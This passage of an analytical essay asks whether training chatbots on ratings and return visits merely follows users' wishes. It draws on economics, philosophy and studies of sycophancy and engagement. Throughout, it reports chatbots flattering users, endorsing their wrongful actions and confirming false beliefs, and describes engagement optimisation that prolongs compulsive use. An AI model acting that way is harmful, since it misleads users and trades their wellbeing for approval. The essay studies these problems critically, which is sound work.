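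Given this finding, training on approval could lead to flattery indirectly. Users may reward a chatbot for being warm, as they seem to have done when Meta AI was trained on their heart reactions and became bubblier. If a warmer chatbot makes more errors, their approval could make it less truthful even if they never preferred a false answer to a true one.

### What this means for the neutrality claim

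In the Meta study, what voters seemed to want differed so much between datasets that it is harder to say the developer only passes on what they want. The study does offer defenders of neutrality a fair point about the voters themselves. If people mostly reward agreement when it is deserved, following them looks less like giving in to vanity, and the developer has less to apologise for.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute part of this difference to how each project collected its votes. A visitor to Chatbot Arena may pick the reply she likes, whereas an annotator for Community Alignment may consider which values a reply expresses. If the instructions, examples and choice of voters change the measured preference, whoever decides these things shapes the chatbot. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds that changes in the raters' state may bias their choices, and proposes a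 way to audit for this.

We don't know how much of the difference comes from the collection method, because the datasets also cover different topics and contain replies from different models, and nobody showed the same replies to the same people under different instructions. A careful method also doesn't guarantee candid preferences. Community Alignment's annotators in the United States still preferred the more agreeable reply to an invalid factual claim more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.1 points.

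Shapira and colleagues conjecture that votes will favour agreement more strongly when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, as with thumbs-ups, because she is more likely than an independent rater to share any misconception in the prompt. The evidence is mixed. Chatbot Arena's large margin on invalid moral claims fits the conjecture, but its overall margin for inappropriate agreement was no larger than that of HH-RLHF. If the conjecture is right, a developer that replaces hired raters with users' own ratings, hoping to impose less on users, would be choosing feedback that favours flattery more.

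The developer has to decide whether to ask "Which reply do you like?" or "Which reply is better advice?" Both are honest questions. The defender might answer that the method of collection only measures opinions, just as a good pollster words her questions carefully to find out what people think without imposing her own views. This works when there is a single opinion to find, but the borrower might answer the two questions differently.

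The developer also has to set β, and the votes don't determine its value. The best candidate for a neutral setting may be the one that makes replies proportional to votes, so that a kind of reply with 60% of the votes appears 60% of the time. In the loan example, that would require a β of about 3.1, and a starting model with different reply frequencies would need a different value. The developer would still have decided that replies should be proportional to votes.

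## Do ratings and return visits show what users want?

If the wording of a question can change the answer, a developer might prefer to watch what users do instead of asking them. Someone who returns to a chatbot the next day has chosen to spend time on it. Economists have long inferred preferences from such choices, and the claim that training on user approval is neutral gets much of its appeal from the idea that developers can do the same.

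### From choices to preferences

In 1938 Paul Samuelson set out what became revealed preference theory. He wanted to explain what consumers buy without relying on feelings that nobody can observe. If a shopper can afford either apples or pears and buys the apples, she has revealed a preference for apples in Samuelson's sense. If she buys the pears on another day, when she can still afford the apples, her choices are inconsistent. When a shopper's choices pass a full set of such tests, an economist can describe her as picking the highest affordable option on a fixed ranking, and use that ranking to predict what she will buy when prices change.

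A person's choices can be predicted without knowing her reasons, but those reasons matter to anyone who wants to serve her well. From 1973 onwards, Amartya Sen argued that choices alone do not identify what a person prefers, let alone what is good for her. One of his examples is a dinner guest who takes an apple when the bowl holds two, but politely takes nothing when only one is left. Her choices look inconsistent to an observer who knows nothing about manners. Sen also pointed to people who act from commitment, such as someone who keeps a promise although breaking it would suit her better. If "preferred" means "chosen", and welfare means getting what one prefers, then keeping the promise was best for her by definition, and the theory cannot describe it as a sacrifice.

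A chatbot's usage records have the same gap. A user may return because the chatbot helped her, because it stores her project's history, or because it is the only one her employer pays for. An A/B test rules out some of these explanations, since the two groups differ only in which model they get. It can show that a new model causes more visits, but not whether users are glad they came back. If choices are only evidence of what benefits people, a developer needs to know when that evidence is misleading.

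### A user in two minds

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) built a mathematical model of this problem for online platforms in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away. In their model, the platform's owner wants only to benefit users but can observe only what they do.

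The user sees a stream of items, such as videos, posts or a chatbot's replies. She has an impulsive self and a reflective self. With probability *p*, an item hooks the impulsive self, and she goes on to the next one without thinking. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the content's "moreishness". Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. It gets an average value of *v* from each item while the session still interests it, and after each item it stays interested with probability *q*. Each item also takes time she could have spent on something else, which would have been worth *W* to her.

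A session therefore has a part that she wants and a part that she doesn't. The wanted part lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and each of them brings a net gain of *v* − *W*. Then she would like to leave, but she carries on for as long as the impulsive self stays hooked. That takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, each of which costs her *W* and gives her nothing. Her expected net benefit is

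$$\text{benefit} = \frac{v - W}{1 - q} - \frac{pW}{1 - p}$$

and the expected length of the session is

$$\text{length} = \frac{1}{1 - q} + \frac{p}{1 - p}$$

The reflective self can foresee this, so she doesn't visit if the benefit would be negative. Moreishness makes a visit longer but less beneficial. The table shows five cases with *W* = 1.

| Content | *v* | *q* | *p* | Items per session | Net benefit |
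|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Stays interesting for longer | 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| More moreish | 3 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| Padded out | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Too moreish | 3 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

Three of these changes lengthen the session from two items to five. One of them more than doubles her benefit, and the other two reduce it. A company that looked only at session length could not tell them apart. If it kept increasing moreishness to get longer sessions, they would be longest at *p* = 0.8, where she consumes six items and gets no net benefit. With slightly more moreishness, she would suddenly quit.

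Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, optimizing for engagement can go wrong in only two ways. If the content with the longest sessions is not the content that benefits users most, it must either be more moreish or hold their interest for longer while giving them less per item. The second case does not involve an impulsive self. Their example of it is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. A chatbot that spreads an answer over five messages would have the same effect.

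They also prove a result that supports the defenders of engagement. If none of the available content is very moreish and each item has about the same value, maximising engagement comes close to maximising benefit. The developer of a tool for checking tax forms might reasonably claim to meet these conditions, but the developer of a romantic companion would find it harder.

The results depend on Kleinberg and colleagues' assumption that the reflective self's preferences are the person's actual preferences, and that the impulsive self is an obstacle to them. Someone who thought the pleasure of the extra items also counted would calculate the benefit differently. The model therefore shows that behaviour can mislead a company that wants to serve its users' considered judgement, but not that the company ought to serve it.

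### Evidence from phones and feeds

People do seem to be divided in roughly this way. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) report a randomised experiment on social media use. It took place in 2020 and included about 2,000 American adults, according to a later policy brief by Allcott and colleagues. The researchers paid some participants to cut down for a while, and let some set limits on their own future screen time. Those who could set limits used social media substantially less, without being paid to. Paid participants kept using it less after the payments stopped, which suggests that it is habit-forming. The researchers fitted an economic model to the results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

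On that estimate, most social media use is not a failure of self-control. The figure also depends on the economic model, and chatbots may differ from social media. But the limits people set on their own use make it hard to judge what they want from behaviour alone. If someone sets a limit on Monday and would like to exceed it on Tuesday, more data about her behaviour won't settle whether the limit or the wish to exceed it shows what she really wants.

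*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared behaviour with what people say they want. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. For each user, they collected the ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown first, based on predicted engagement, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

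Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they rated its choices 0.18 standard deviations lower than the recent ones. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger and left readers feeling worse about their political opponents. Twitter had found in tests that people spent more time on the site with this algorithm. Time spent therefore matched users' stated wishes only weakly in general and conflicted with them on politics.

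Ranking by stated preferences instead also had problems. Milli and colleagues simulated a feed of the tweets that each user said they wanted. It was less angry but contained fewer tweets from the other political side. It reduced hostility towards the reader's own side and left hostility towards opponents about the same. Stated preferences may not always narrow what people see, since an earlier study of Facebook found that they reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. The effects on readers' feelings may also fade. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram, lasting up to three months, in which the ranking algorithm had no significant effect on how people felt about their opponents.

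### When two kinds of behaviour disagree

Developers of companion chatbots tried optimising for engagement early on. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments at Chai Research, whose app lets people talk to artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. A language model, small by today's standards, generated four candidate replies to each message, and a reward model selected the one to send.

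Irvine and colleagues trained three reward models on different kinds of user behaviour. One predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, another whether she would accept the reply without pressing the button for a new one, and the third whether she would do both. They gave a chatbot with each reward model to a separate group of new users for 30 days, and compared the results with those of a chatbot that had no reward model.

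| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most increased return visits the least. The retention figures each have a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the exact gap is uncertain, but the pattern fits the model of the divided user, in which the impulsive self can prolong a session but the reflective self decides whether to start one. Under that model, a return visit is better evidence that the user benefited than a long conversation is.

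Return visits are also weaker evidence than they would be under the model, which assumes that the reflective self foresees how each visit will go. Allcott and colleagues found that people paid too little attention to how habits form and were partly unaware of their own self-control problems. Someone who wrongly expects to stay for five minutes may return every evening to a product she would avoid if she knew how long she would stay. Using the product may also change what she wants, in which case her return would be hard to interpret even if she had predicted her behaviour correctly.

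The table bears more directly on the neutrality claim, because a developer would have picked one chatbot by conversation length and another by retention, even though Chai's users supplied all the data. Irvine and colleagues, not the users, chose between those measures, and they needed a view of what the app was for to do it. They thought a social chatbot should above all be engaging and entertaining, and described retention as the overall measure that companies often try to optimise.

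Chai also asked users for ratings of one to four stars. The ratings gave it little information, because 84% were four stars. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, which was within the margin of error, whereas one that predicted ratings of at least three stars lengthened them by 9.8%. In this app, ratings were more useful for avoiding bad replies than for finding excellent ones.

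### People can rate advice highly without seeing what it does

The borrower gave a thumbs-up to the reply that misled her about her loan. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested whether something similar happens with advice about other people. They first found that, across 11 models, chatbots endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. When given Reddit posts whose writers the forum's community had judged wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

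They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of these disputes and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 participants described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed either to endorse or to disapprove of their actions.

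After the live conversation, participants with the endorsing chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right than those with the disapproving one, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, at 43 to 62% for feeling in the right and 21 to 28% for willingness to repair. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had received support apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received criticism. Yet people rated the supportive replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, and in the live experiment they were 13% more likely to say they would use the supportive chatbot again.

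These results show that ratings can favour a reply that makes people less willing to make peace, but they don't show how much harm ordinary flattery does. According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, the chatbot in the critical condition was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so the experiment compares a flatterer with a harsh critic. Users might have liked a fair-minded adviser more than the critic. The experiment had no neutral condition, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as support. The researchers also didn't know who was at fault in the live conversations, so some participants who became surer that they were right may have been right.

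In a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Meng (2026) accepted that the experiments had established a causal effect but argued that questions of method and interpretation remained. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues conceded that any single human comparison is imperfect, because people use chatbots as advisers, editors and assistants and expect different amounts of agreement from each. They had compared chatbots with strangers who had no stake in the dispute, and it is unknown whether friends would have differed from the chatbots more or less. This limitation affects the 49% figure more than the experiments, which compared two chatbots.

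The most important finding for ratings is that participants often failed to recognise flattery. They described the endorsing chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the critical one, and a user who takes flattery for an impartial opinion will rate it as one. One reason for the confusion may be that chatbots rarely tell users outright that they are right. In an example from Stanford (2026), a user had pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed, and the chatbot replied that the user's actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

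### Regret shows up in ratings, but deception may not

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern outside the laboratory, in conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. For *Who's in Charge?*, they used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead the user to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not her own, or act against her values. Examples include confirming that a user is the victim of a conspiracy, declaring her partner "toxic", and writing messages to a lover for her to send word for word. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, which involved false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

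The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. Among conversations with signs that the harm had already happened, ratings were still above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted or made judgements against their own values. Some users who had sent messages written by Claude regretted it at once and said things like "it wasn't me".

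Part of this contrast comes from the method, since the classifiers often identified the second kind of case by the user's expressions of regret. But the contrast also makes sense, because a person who sends a message that doesn't sound like her can notice the mistake, especially if the recipient is hurt. If she has instead come to believe a conspiracy theory, she thinks the chatbot helped her see the truth, so she has no reason to complain.

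The study can't show that users liked these conversations because of the harmful element. Each rating covered a whole conversation, nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply, and people who leave ratings may differ from other users. When Sharma and colleagues used Anthropic's own reward model to choose among up to 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts, the rate of disempowering replies changed little. Anthropic had trained that model to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, so other criteria may have offset users' apparent preference for disempowering replies, though not enough to make such replies less common.

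### Does heavy use do people harm?

Return visits may not closely track how much users benefit. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* describes a four-week randomised trial with nearly 1,000 people, in which those who used ChatGPT for longer each day tended to report worse outcomes on measures such as loneliness and emotional dependence on the chatbot.

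This correlation doesn't show that heavy use made people lonely. The researchers assigned participants to features such as voice or text but let them decide how long to talk, and lonely people may talk more. Other results also count against treating engagement as harmful in itself. A more engaging voice led to no worse outcomes than a neutral voice or text. People who had personal conversations reported more loneliness but, at moderate levels of use, less emotional dependence. Most people's use of ChatGPT involved little emotion. Still, the correlation does show that a developer can't take long hours of use as a sign that a user is doing well.

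### In defence of ratings and return visits

Defenders of these signals can point out that people's considered opinions are unreliable too. Someone may say in a survey that she wants balanced political news because it sounds respectable, then find it dull for good reasons. Luck also affects regret. A user who sends a sensible apology on a chatbot's advice may blame the chatbot if the recipient rejects it. In Milli and colleagues' study, the feed that people said they wanted showed them less content from the other political side, which many reformers would not consider an improvement.

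People may also knowingly seek comfort. Suppose a man whose partner has just left him tells a chatbot that he wants somebody on his side tonight and will think about his own faults next week. If he then gives a supportive reply a thumbs-up, the rating is good evidence that he got what he wanted. He knows the support is one-sided, whereas many participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments thought they were getting an objective opinion. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that high ratings for disempowering conversations could reflect a robust desire to defer to others, and they don't consider deference harmful in itself.

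Return visits often do reflect how useful a product is. People tend to abandon a calculator that gives wrong answers or a translator that nobody can understand. When users can quickly see whether a reply worked, as with code that either runs or doesn't, their behaviour is probably a better guide to what they need than any expert's prediction. Ratings and return visits are least reliable when the user can't check the answer, when the product is habit-forming, or when the harm comes later or falls on somebody else.

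### Which signals do better?

A developer can learn more by combining signals than by choosing one. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest comparing session length with the number of visitors. If sessions grow longer while fewer people visit, the product has probably become harder to stop using. This assumes people avoid products that waste their time, which is only partly true if they misjudge their own habits. A developer could also insert an occasional pause and see who leaves. Users who still want something from the product will mostly continue, while those who were only hooked get a chance to stop.

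Regret surveys ask people whether they spent more time than they wanted. In the moreish case in the first table, a user answering accurately would say they wanted two items and consumed five. The developer has to assume that people remember their use correctly and answer honestly. The developer also shouldn't try to reduce regret to zero, because a user who never opens the app has nothing to regret, and some content that is a little moreish may still be worth having.

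Delayed ratings would record the borrower's later, better-informed opinion of the reply about her loan, but they work only if she remembers what the chatbot said and still uses the product when the developer asks. The right delay depends on the subject. A week might be enough for a recipe or an email, but too short for advice about a career.

When people decide whether to pay for a chatbot, they compare it with other things they could buy, so willingness to pay can filter out use that they barely value. But it gives more influence to people with more money, and a habit can make someone willing to pay for a product she would like to give up. It is also a poor measure when buyers don't know what they are getting. The borrower, for example, might have paid extra for the chatbot that congratulated her. Paying for a tool that limits one's own use is better evidence of what someone wants, because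 it suggests that she has noticed a conflict between what she does and what she wants.

All these methods rely on users eventually finding out that something went wrong. That is a reasonable assumption about a loan, because the lender sends statements. But a user who still believes in the conspiracy a year later would probably give a delayed rating as favourable as her original thumbs-up, and a developer could discover the problem only by checking whether what the chatbot told her was true.

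## Can preferences be laundered without adding the developer's own values?

A developer that discovers a reply was wrong may ignore a user's thumbs-up and still claim to be following her wishes, arguing that she would not have liked the reply if she had known. Philosophers call this laundering a preference, and economists call it purification. This could protect the neutrality claim from the problem of misleading ratings, provided the corrections come from the user.

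Suppose a woman plans to sell boxes of home-cooked meals by subscription. Each box would cost her $14 to make and sell for $12, and she expects to make up the difference by selling more. In fact, she would lose another $2 with every box she sold. She asks a chatbot about the plan, and when it calls the plan brilliant, she gives the reply a thumbs-up. Hardly anyone would want the developer to train on that rating, but it is harder to explain why without relying on the developer's own idea of good advice.

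### Mistakes and malice

In the essay that Sen and Williams reprinted, Harsanyi distinguished a person's manifest preferences from her true ones. Her behaviour shows her manifest preferences, which may rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. Her true preferences are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in the state of mind best suited to rational choice. Harsanyi thought only true preferences should count towards social welfare.

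The planner's thumbs-up seems to fit this account. She was excited and overlooked what her own figures meant. If she understood that she would lose $2 on every box, she would presumably want the chatbot to say so.

Harsanyi also excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice from social welfare, though he accepted that these may be a person's true preferences. Suppose a man asks a chatbot for a message that will humiliate a former colleague, and gives the cruel draft a thumbs-up. If he knows all the facts and is calm, there is no error to correct. Harsanyi excluded such preferences on moral grounds, because utilitarians care about other people's preferences out of goodwill, and goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help him hurt another. He wrote that such a person still belongs to the moral community, "but not with his whole personality".

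Most people would agree about the cruel message, but a developer that ignores the man's thumbs-up is judging his wishes, whereas with the planner it could claim to be carrying out hers. Harsanyi left the boundary between such cases for another occasion, mentioning only in a footnote that the philosopher Leonard Nelson held that only legitimate interests deserve respect but gave no clear test of legitimacy.

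Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, examines an attempt to decide which preferences to exclude on grounds of equality alone. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin separated personal preferences, about what one gets oneself, from external preferences, about what other people get. He argued that counting external preferences counts some people twice, because a person's prospects would then depend on how much others respect or like her, as well as on what they want for themselves. H. L. A. Hart objected that ignoring these preferences looks more like undercounting the people who hold them. Chang agrees with Dworkin that external preferences should be excluded, but finds that the double-counting argument persuades only people who already think so for other reasons. Chang's own reasons are openly liberal, so a developer that adopted them would be defending a value.

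### Filtering what goes in and what comes out

The political philosopher Robert Goodin thought that much more laundering could be based on people's own preferences. His chapter *Laundering preferences*, in *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy* (1995), starts from the complaint that a purely preference-based morality can't distinguish feeding a starving person from indulging a sadist. The usual remedy is to give people rights, which rule out certain results. Goodin calls this an output filter, because it removes an option no matter how much people want it. He contrasts it with an input filter, which excludes certain preferences before they are counted.

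Developers use both kinds. Cleaning the reward data is an input filter, since the developer drops or corrects some ratings before it fits the reward model. A fixed rule of behaviour, such as "never call a plan profitable when its own figures show a loss", is an output filter, since it applies however many users would enjoy the forbidden reply. (A penalty on agreement, which lowers a reply's score without forbidding it, falls somewhere in between.)

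Goodin points out that an output filter can't fully replace an input filter. Even if a rule removes the worst option, the objectionable preference can still affect the choice among the rest. The rule about profits stops the chatbot from telling the planner that she will make money. But if the developer still trains on her thumbs-up, the training rewards the permitted reply closest to that promise, perhaps three paragraphs about her vision followed by a brief mention of costs. An output filter can also remove too much. The same rule might stop the chatbot from writing a parody of an investor pitch for someone who wants one.

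Goodin favours input filters mainly out of respect for the people whom degrading preferences target. He thinks counting such a preference already insults the person it is aimed at, even if a right later protects her from harm. This reason fits the cruel message better than the meal boxes, where an input filter's advantage is mostly practical. Goodin also accepts output filters as a backup.

A developer that uses an input filter must also decide what to do with the ratings it distrusts. Suppose 100 users with similar plans compare a reply that praises the plan with a candid one, and 60 prefer the praise. Follow-up questions show that 30 of those 60 had not noticed that the praising reply was less candid. The developer could ignore those 30 ratings, or assume that these users would have preferred the candid reply had they noticed.

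| What happens to the 30 votes | Praise | Candour | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as cast | 60 | 40 | 0.41 for praise |
| Struck out | 30 | 40 | 0.29 for candour |
| Switched to candour | 30 | 70 | 0.85 for candour |

Removing the votes assumes less about what these users want, but it leaves them with no say, which is close to Hart's complaint. Switching the votes attributes to them a preference they never expressed. The two methods produce gaps of very different sizes, and strong training would exaggerate the difference.

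### Five reasons to discount a thumbs-up

Goodin offers five grounds for laundering a preference. All five can apply to the planner's thumbs-up, but some depend much more than others on what she herself wants.

The simplest explanation is that a choice may not reflect a preference. People choose without full information, without a vivid sense of the alternatives, or to avoid responsibility. The planner thought "brilliant" was an honest judgment that the business would make money, so her click doesn't show that she prefers praise to a warning. A developer can test this explanation by pointing out the loss to a sample of users and asking them to rate the reply again. If most change their ratings, that is good evidence that the original clicks didn't reflect their preferences.

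People might also agree to give up certain preferences if everybody else does the same. Goodin is writing about people who want to meddle in one another's lives, but the idea extends to training, because one user's rating affects the chatbot that others use. Suppose there are 1,000 users. Each thumbs-up for flattery benefits the person who clicks by 1 unit but makes the chatbot slightly less reliable, a loss of 0.01 units for every user. Each user gains by clicking, but if they all click, each gains 1 unit and loses 10. They would all be better off under a rule that such clicks don't count. Goodin allows the agreement to be hypothetical, and for a chatbot it nearly always would be. The developer would have to guess what its users would agree to, which depends on how much they value reliability.

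A third ground is that people have preferences about their own preferences. The planner may have written in the chatbot's settings that she has a weakness for compliments and wants blunt criticism. If she then rewards a compliment, the developer can cite her own instruction as a reason to discount the click. This is probably the best case for laundering, although most users never write such an instruction. But Goodin notes that if preferences differed only in strength, we would have no reason to favour a weak wish not to enjoy compliments over a strong enjoyment of them. To side with her considered wish, we have to add a claim about its importance to her self-respect, or about the difference between what she values and what merely moves her.

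Preferences that people acknowledge can also imply others that they don't. Goodin borrows an example from the philosopher Gerald Dworkin about a driver who knows the risks of the road but won't fasten his seat belt. The driver's plans and commitments imply that he wants to stay healthy, whatever he says about the belt. Similarly, if the planner says the business has to pay her rent, she has reason to want to hear about the loss.

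Goodin also uses Jon Elster's account of a paradox in Hegel. Elster compares a master seeking recognition from his slave to a nation receiving diplomatic recognition from its own colony. Such recognition is worthless because the colony was in no position to refuse it. Likewise, if the planner wants praise as a verdict on her plan, she must want a chatbot that can withhold it. The argument fails if she just enjoys kind words. Implicit preferences are also easy to find if one looks for them. Gerald Dworkin thought it "safe to predict" that the driver's calculations contained an inconsistency somewhere, and a developer could say the same of almost any user who likes a reply the developer dislikes.

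Goodin's last ground concerns the purpose of adding up preferences. He quotes Harsanyi's argument that if we count people's preferences out of sympathy, we have no reason to count those that conflict with sympathy. He compares this with John Stuart Mill's view of slavery, that respect for people's freedom gives us no reason to respect a decision to give it up. By the same reasoning, a developer that counts thumbs-ups to learn what helps people shouldn't count one that it knows rewarded bad advice. But if it counts them to increase use, it has reason to include the planner's click. Which approvals count therefore depends on the developer's purpose, which the planner didn't choose.

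Goodin accepts that this last reason lies in the decision process, not in the person's own preferences. He adds that we may sometimes want to launder preferences more thoroughly than his grounds allow, and would then have to rely on ideals that don't depend on what people want.

Goodin thinks laundering is easiest to justify when people do it themselves. Anthropologists in Thailand found that villagers often voted on public works differently from how they had said they would, and that they gave more weight to the community as they discussed the decision. His explanation is that people have several sets of preferences, and a public decision brings out the more public-spirited ones. A developer could apply this by asking users how the chatbot should respond to anyone with a plan like the planner's, instead of asking whether they enjoyed its response to their own. The developer would still choose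 the question, but users would launder their own preferences.

### Is there a rational person inside?

A developer who launders a rating by asking what the user "really" prefers assumes that the question has an answer. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that it often doesn't. They criticise behavioural economists who treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and then try to work out what a person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and perfect self-control. They argue that this treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts its decisions, and they know of no psychological theory that supports the existence of such an agent.

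They illustrate the problem with a 1990 experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler. Some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others received the mug first and said whether they would sell it back for the same sums. Every student would leave with either a mug or some money, so the two groups faced the same options. Yet the median value of the mug was $3.12 for those choosing and $7.12 for those selling, probably because losing something feels more significant than gaining it.

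Suppose one student would give both median answers. If somebody offers her $5, she takes the money when asked to choose between it and the mug, but keeps the mug when asked whether she would sell it. It seems irrational for the wording to matter so much, but we can't tell from the inconsistency whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

Ratings can be inconsistent in the same way. Suppose the planner has now noticed that she would lose $2 a box. In the evening she still prefers an encouraging reply, but the next morning she prefers a critical one. Her change of mind doesn't show which rating was the mistake. A developer could treat the morning rating as her true preference because she is calmer then, but she may also be gloomier, and a little encouragement might keep her working on a better plan.

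Purification may not settle the matter even if we imagine the planner as perfectly rational. Infante and colleagues imagine a person called SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He is otherwise like Joe, an ordinary man who picks whichever of cake and fruit is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner knows exactly how the fruit would benefit his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But if those facts don't establish which matters more, he can follow the same inclination as Joe without making any error of reasoning. Similarly, by reasoning better, the planner would learn what her business will lose, but not necessarily how much encouragement she should want.

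Infante and colleagues do accept some corrections. Energy companies often sell exactly the same product at different prices, and customers don't always find the cheapest. It's reasonable to call this a mistake because everyone can rank the prices, and customers presumably want to pay less. The planner's original thumbs-up was the same kind of mistake, since anyone can see that $12 is less than $14, and she presumably wants to make money.

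They also suggest a more modest term, regularisation, for how economists tidy up inconsistent preferences. An economic model of unemployment may require every job seeker to have one home, although some people have two and others have none. Economists then assign locations more or less arbitrarily, without claiming to have discovered where these people truly live. A developer that needs one score for each reply could treat conflicting ratings in the same way. That would be legitimate engineering, but the developer couldn't describe the scores as its users' true preferences.

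### Purification without the inner agent

Hausman replied that purification doesn't need an inner agent. He pointed to someone like Joe, who generally cares about his health and appearance and regrets his occasional sugar binges. From these facts, we can infer that he would choose fruit if he were thinking clearly. Hausman also suggested that experimenters could discover people's preferences by presenting the options without bias.

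In *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante and colleagues answer with a fuller description of Joe. He does value his health, but he also values small pleasures and thinks life should leave room for spontaneity. When he looks in the mirror, he regrets the cake he ate. But if he had reached the cafeteria with only enough money for fruit, he would have regretted not bringing more. Asking him which situation brings out his true self doesn't help, because his answer may depend on where he is when we ask.

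They also doubt that there is an unbiased way to present the options. People sometimes choose one of two options but put a higher price on the other when they value each separately. Neither method is obviously biased. Similarly, a developer might find that users prefer one reply in side-by-side votes and another in star ratings, and it couldn't tell from those results alone which to trust.

Beck (2022), in *The econ within or the econ above*, offers a more systematic defence. Beck defines a person's purified preferences as those of an imaginary version of her whose attitudes are coherent but otherwise differ as little as possible from her actual ones. This requires only a standard of coherence, not a hidden reasoner in her head. For example, if the planner intends to make a living from her business, believes this requires listening to criticism, and believes it's up to her whether she listens,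 coherence requires her to intend to listen.

However, there may be several equally small ways to make someone coherent. The planner could start listening to criticism, or she could stop trying to make a living from the meal boxes and treat them as a hobby. Beck would break such ties with widely shared beliefs about what is good for people. Most of us think financial security is good for people, so the developer should assume that she would keep trying to make a living and accept the criticism. Beck doesn't let these beliefs overrule a coherent person who wants something unusual, but acknowledges that relying on them commits defenders of purification to a minimal view of welfare, which some of them would rather avoid to stay neutral.

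The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a more cautious method. They first discard choices that involve an identifiable mistake. They then rank one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when both are available. If the remaining choices conflict, they accept that there is no answer. The student with two valuations for the mug prefers the mug to $2 and $8 to the mug, because she would make those choices however the question was put. For any sum between $3.12 and $7.12, the method can't rank the mug against the money.

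Bernheim later set out two conditions for calling a choice a mistake. The person must have misunderstood her options despite available information to the contrary, and she would have chosen differently if she had understood them. The planner meets the first condition, since the costs and prices were in her own plan. She meets the second if she would have preferred a warning. If her plan would fail only because of a rival's secret launch, her thumbs-up would not count as a mistake, but Harsanyi would still want to know what she would think with all the facts.

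*On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (Thoma, 2020) defends this method against the charge that it relies on an inner rational agent. Thoma accepts much of the criticism of purification. If true preferences already exist in people's minds, then anyone who chooses inconsistently must be acting against their own better judgement, which is implausible. If they are only the preferences people would have in better circumstances, they may be a poor guide to what people want now. In Thoma's example, someone who already knew everything might have no wish to read or learn. A planner who knew everything would likewise have no use for a chatbot's opinion, so a developer may not learn what the actual planner wants from a chatbot by imagining her.

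Thoma proposes starting with what people want for its own sake, such as a secure income or a sense of achievement. People form preferences between particular options by weighing these desires, often only when they have to choose. If the planner chooses the same option in every situation, that is good evidence that it serves her desires better. If her choices vary and she hasn't made an identifiable mistake, her desires may be too vague to decide the matter. In *The precision fallacy* (2026), Thoma makes the related point that standard economic theory treats people's attitudes as precise when they are often fuzzy.

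This is the most convincing defence of purification because it doesn't require the developer to invent an answer. An economist can leave a gap in a ranking, but a chatbot still has to reply to the planner, so its developer has to train it to do something when the user's preferences don't determine an answer.

### An impossibility result

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2022), in *Preference Purification in Behavioural Welfare Economics*, present the dispute as a choice between axioms. They identify four in the ways that economists define welfare, which can be put roughly as follows:

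1. Normative individualism: what is good for a person depends on her own preferences.
2. Behavioural context-independence: her choices don't change with irrelevant features of the situation.
3. Normative context-independence: the preferences that matter for her welfare don't change with such features.
4. Consumer sovereignty: the preferences that matter are those she shows in her choices.

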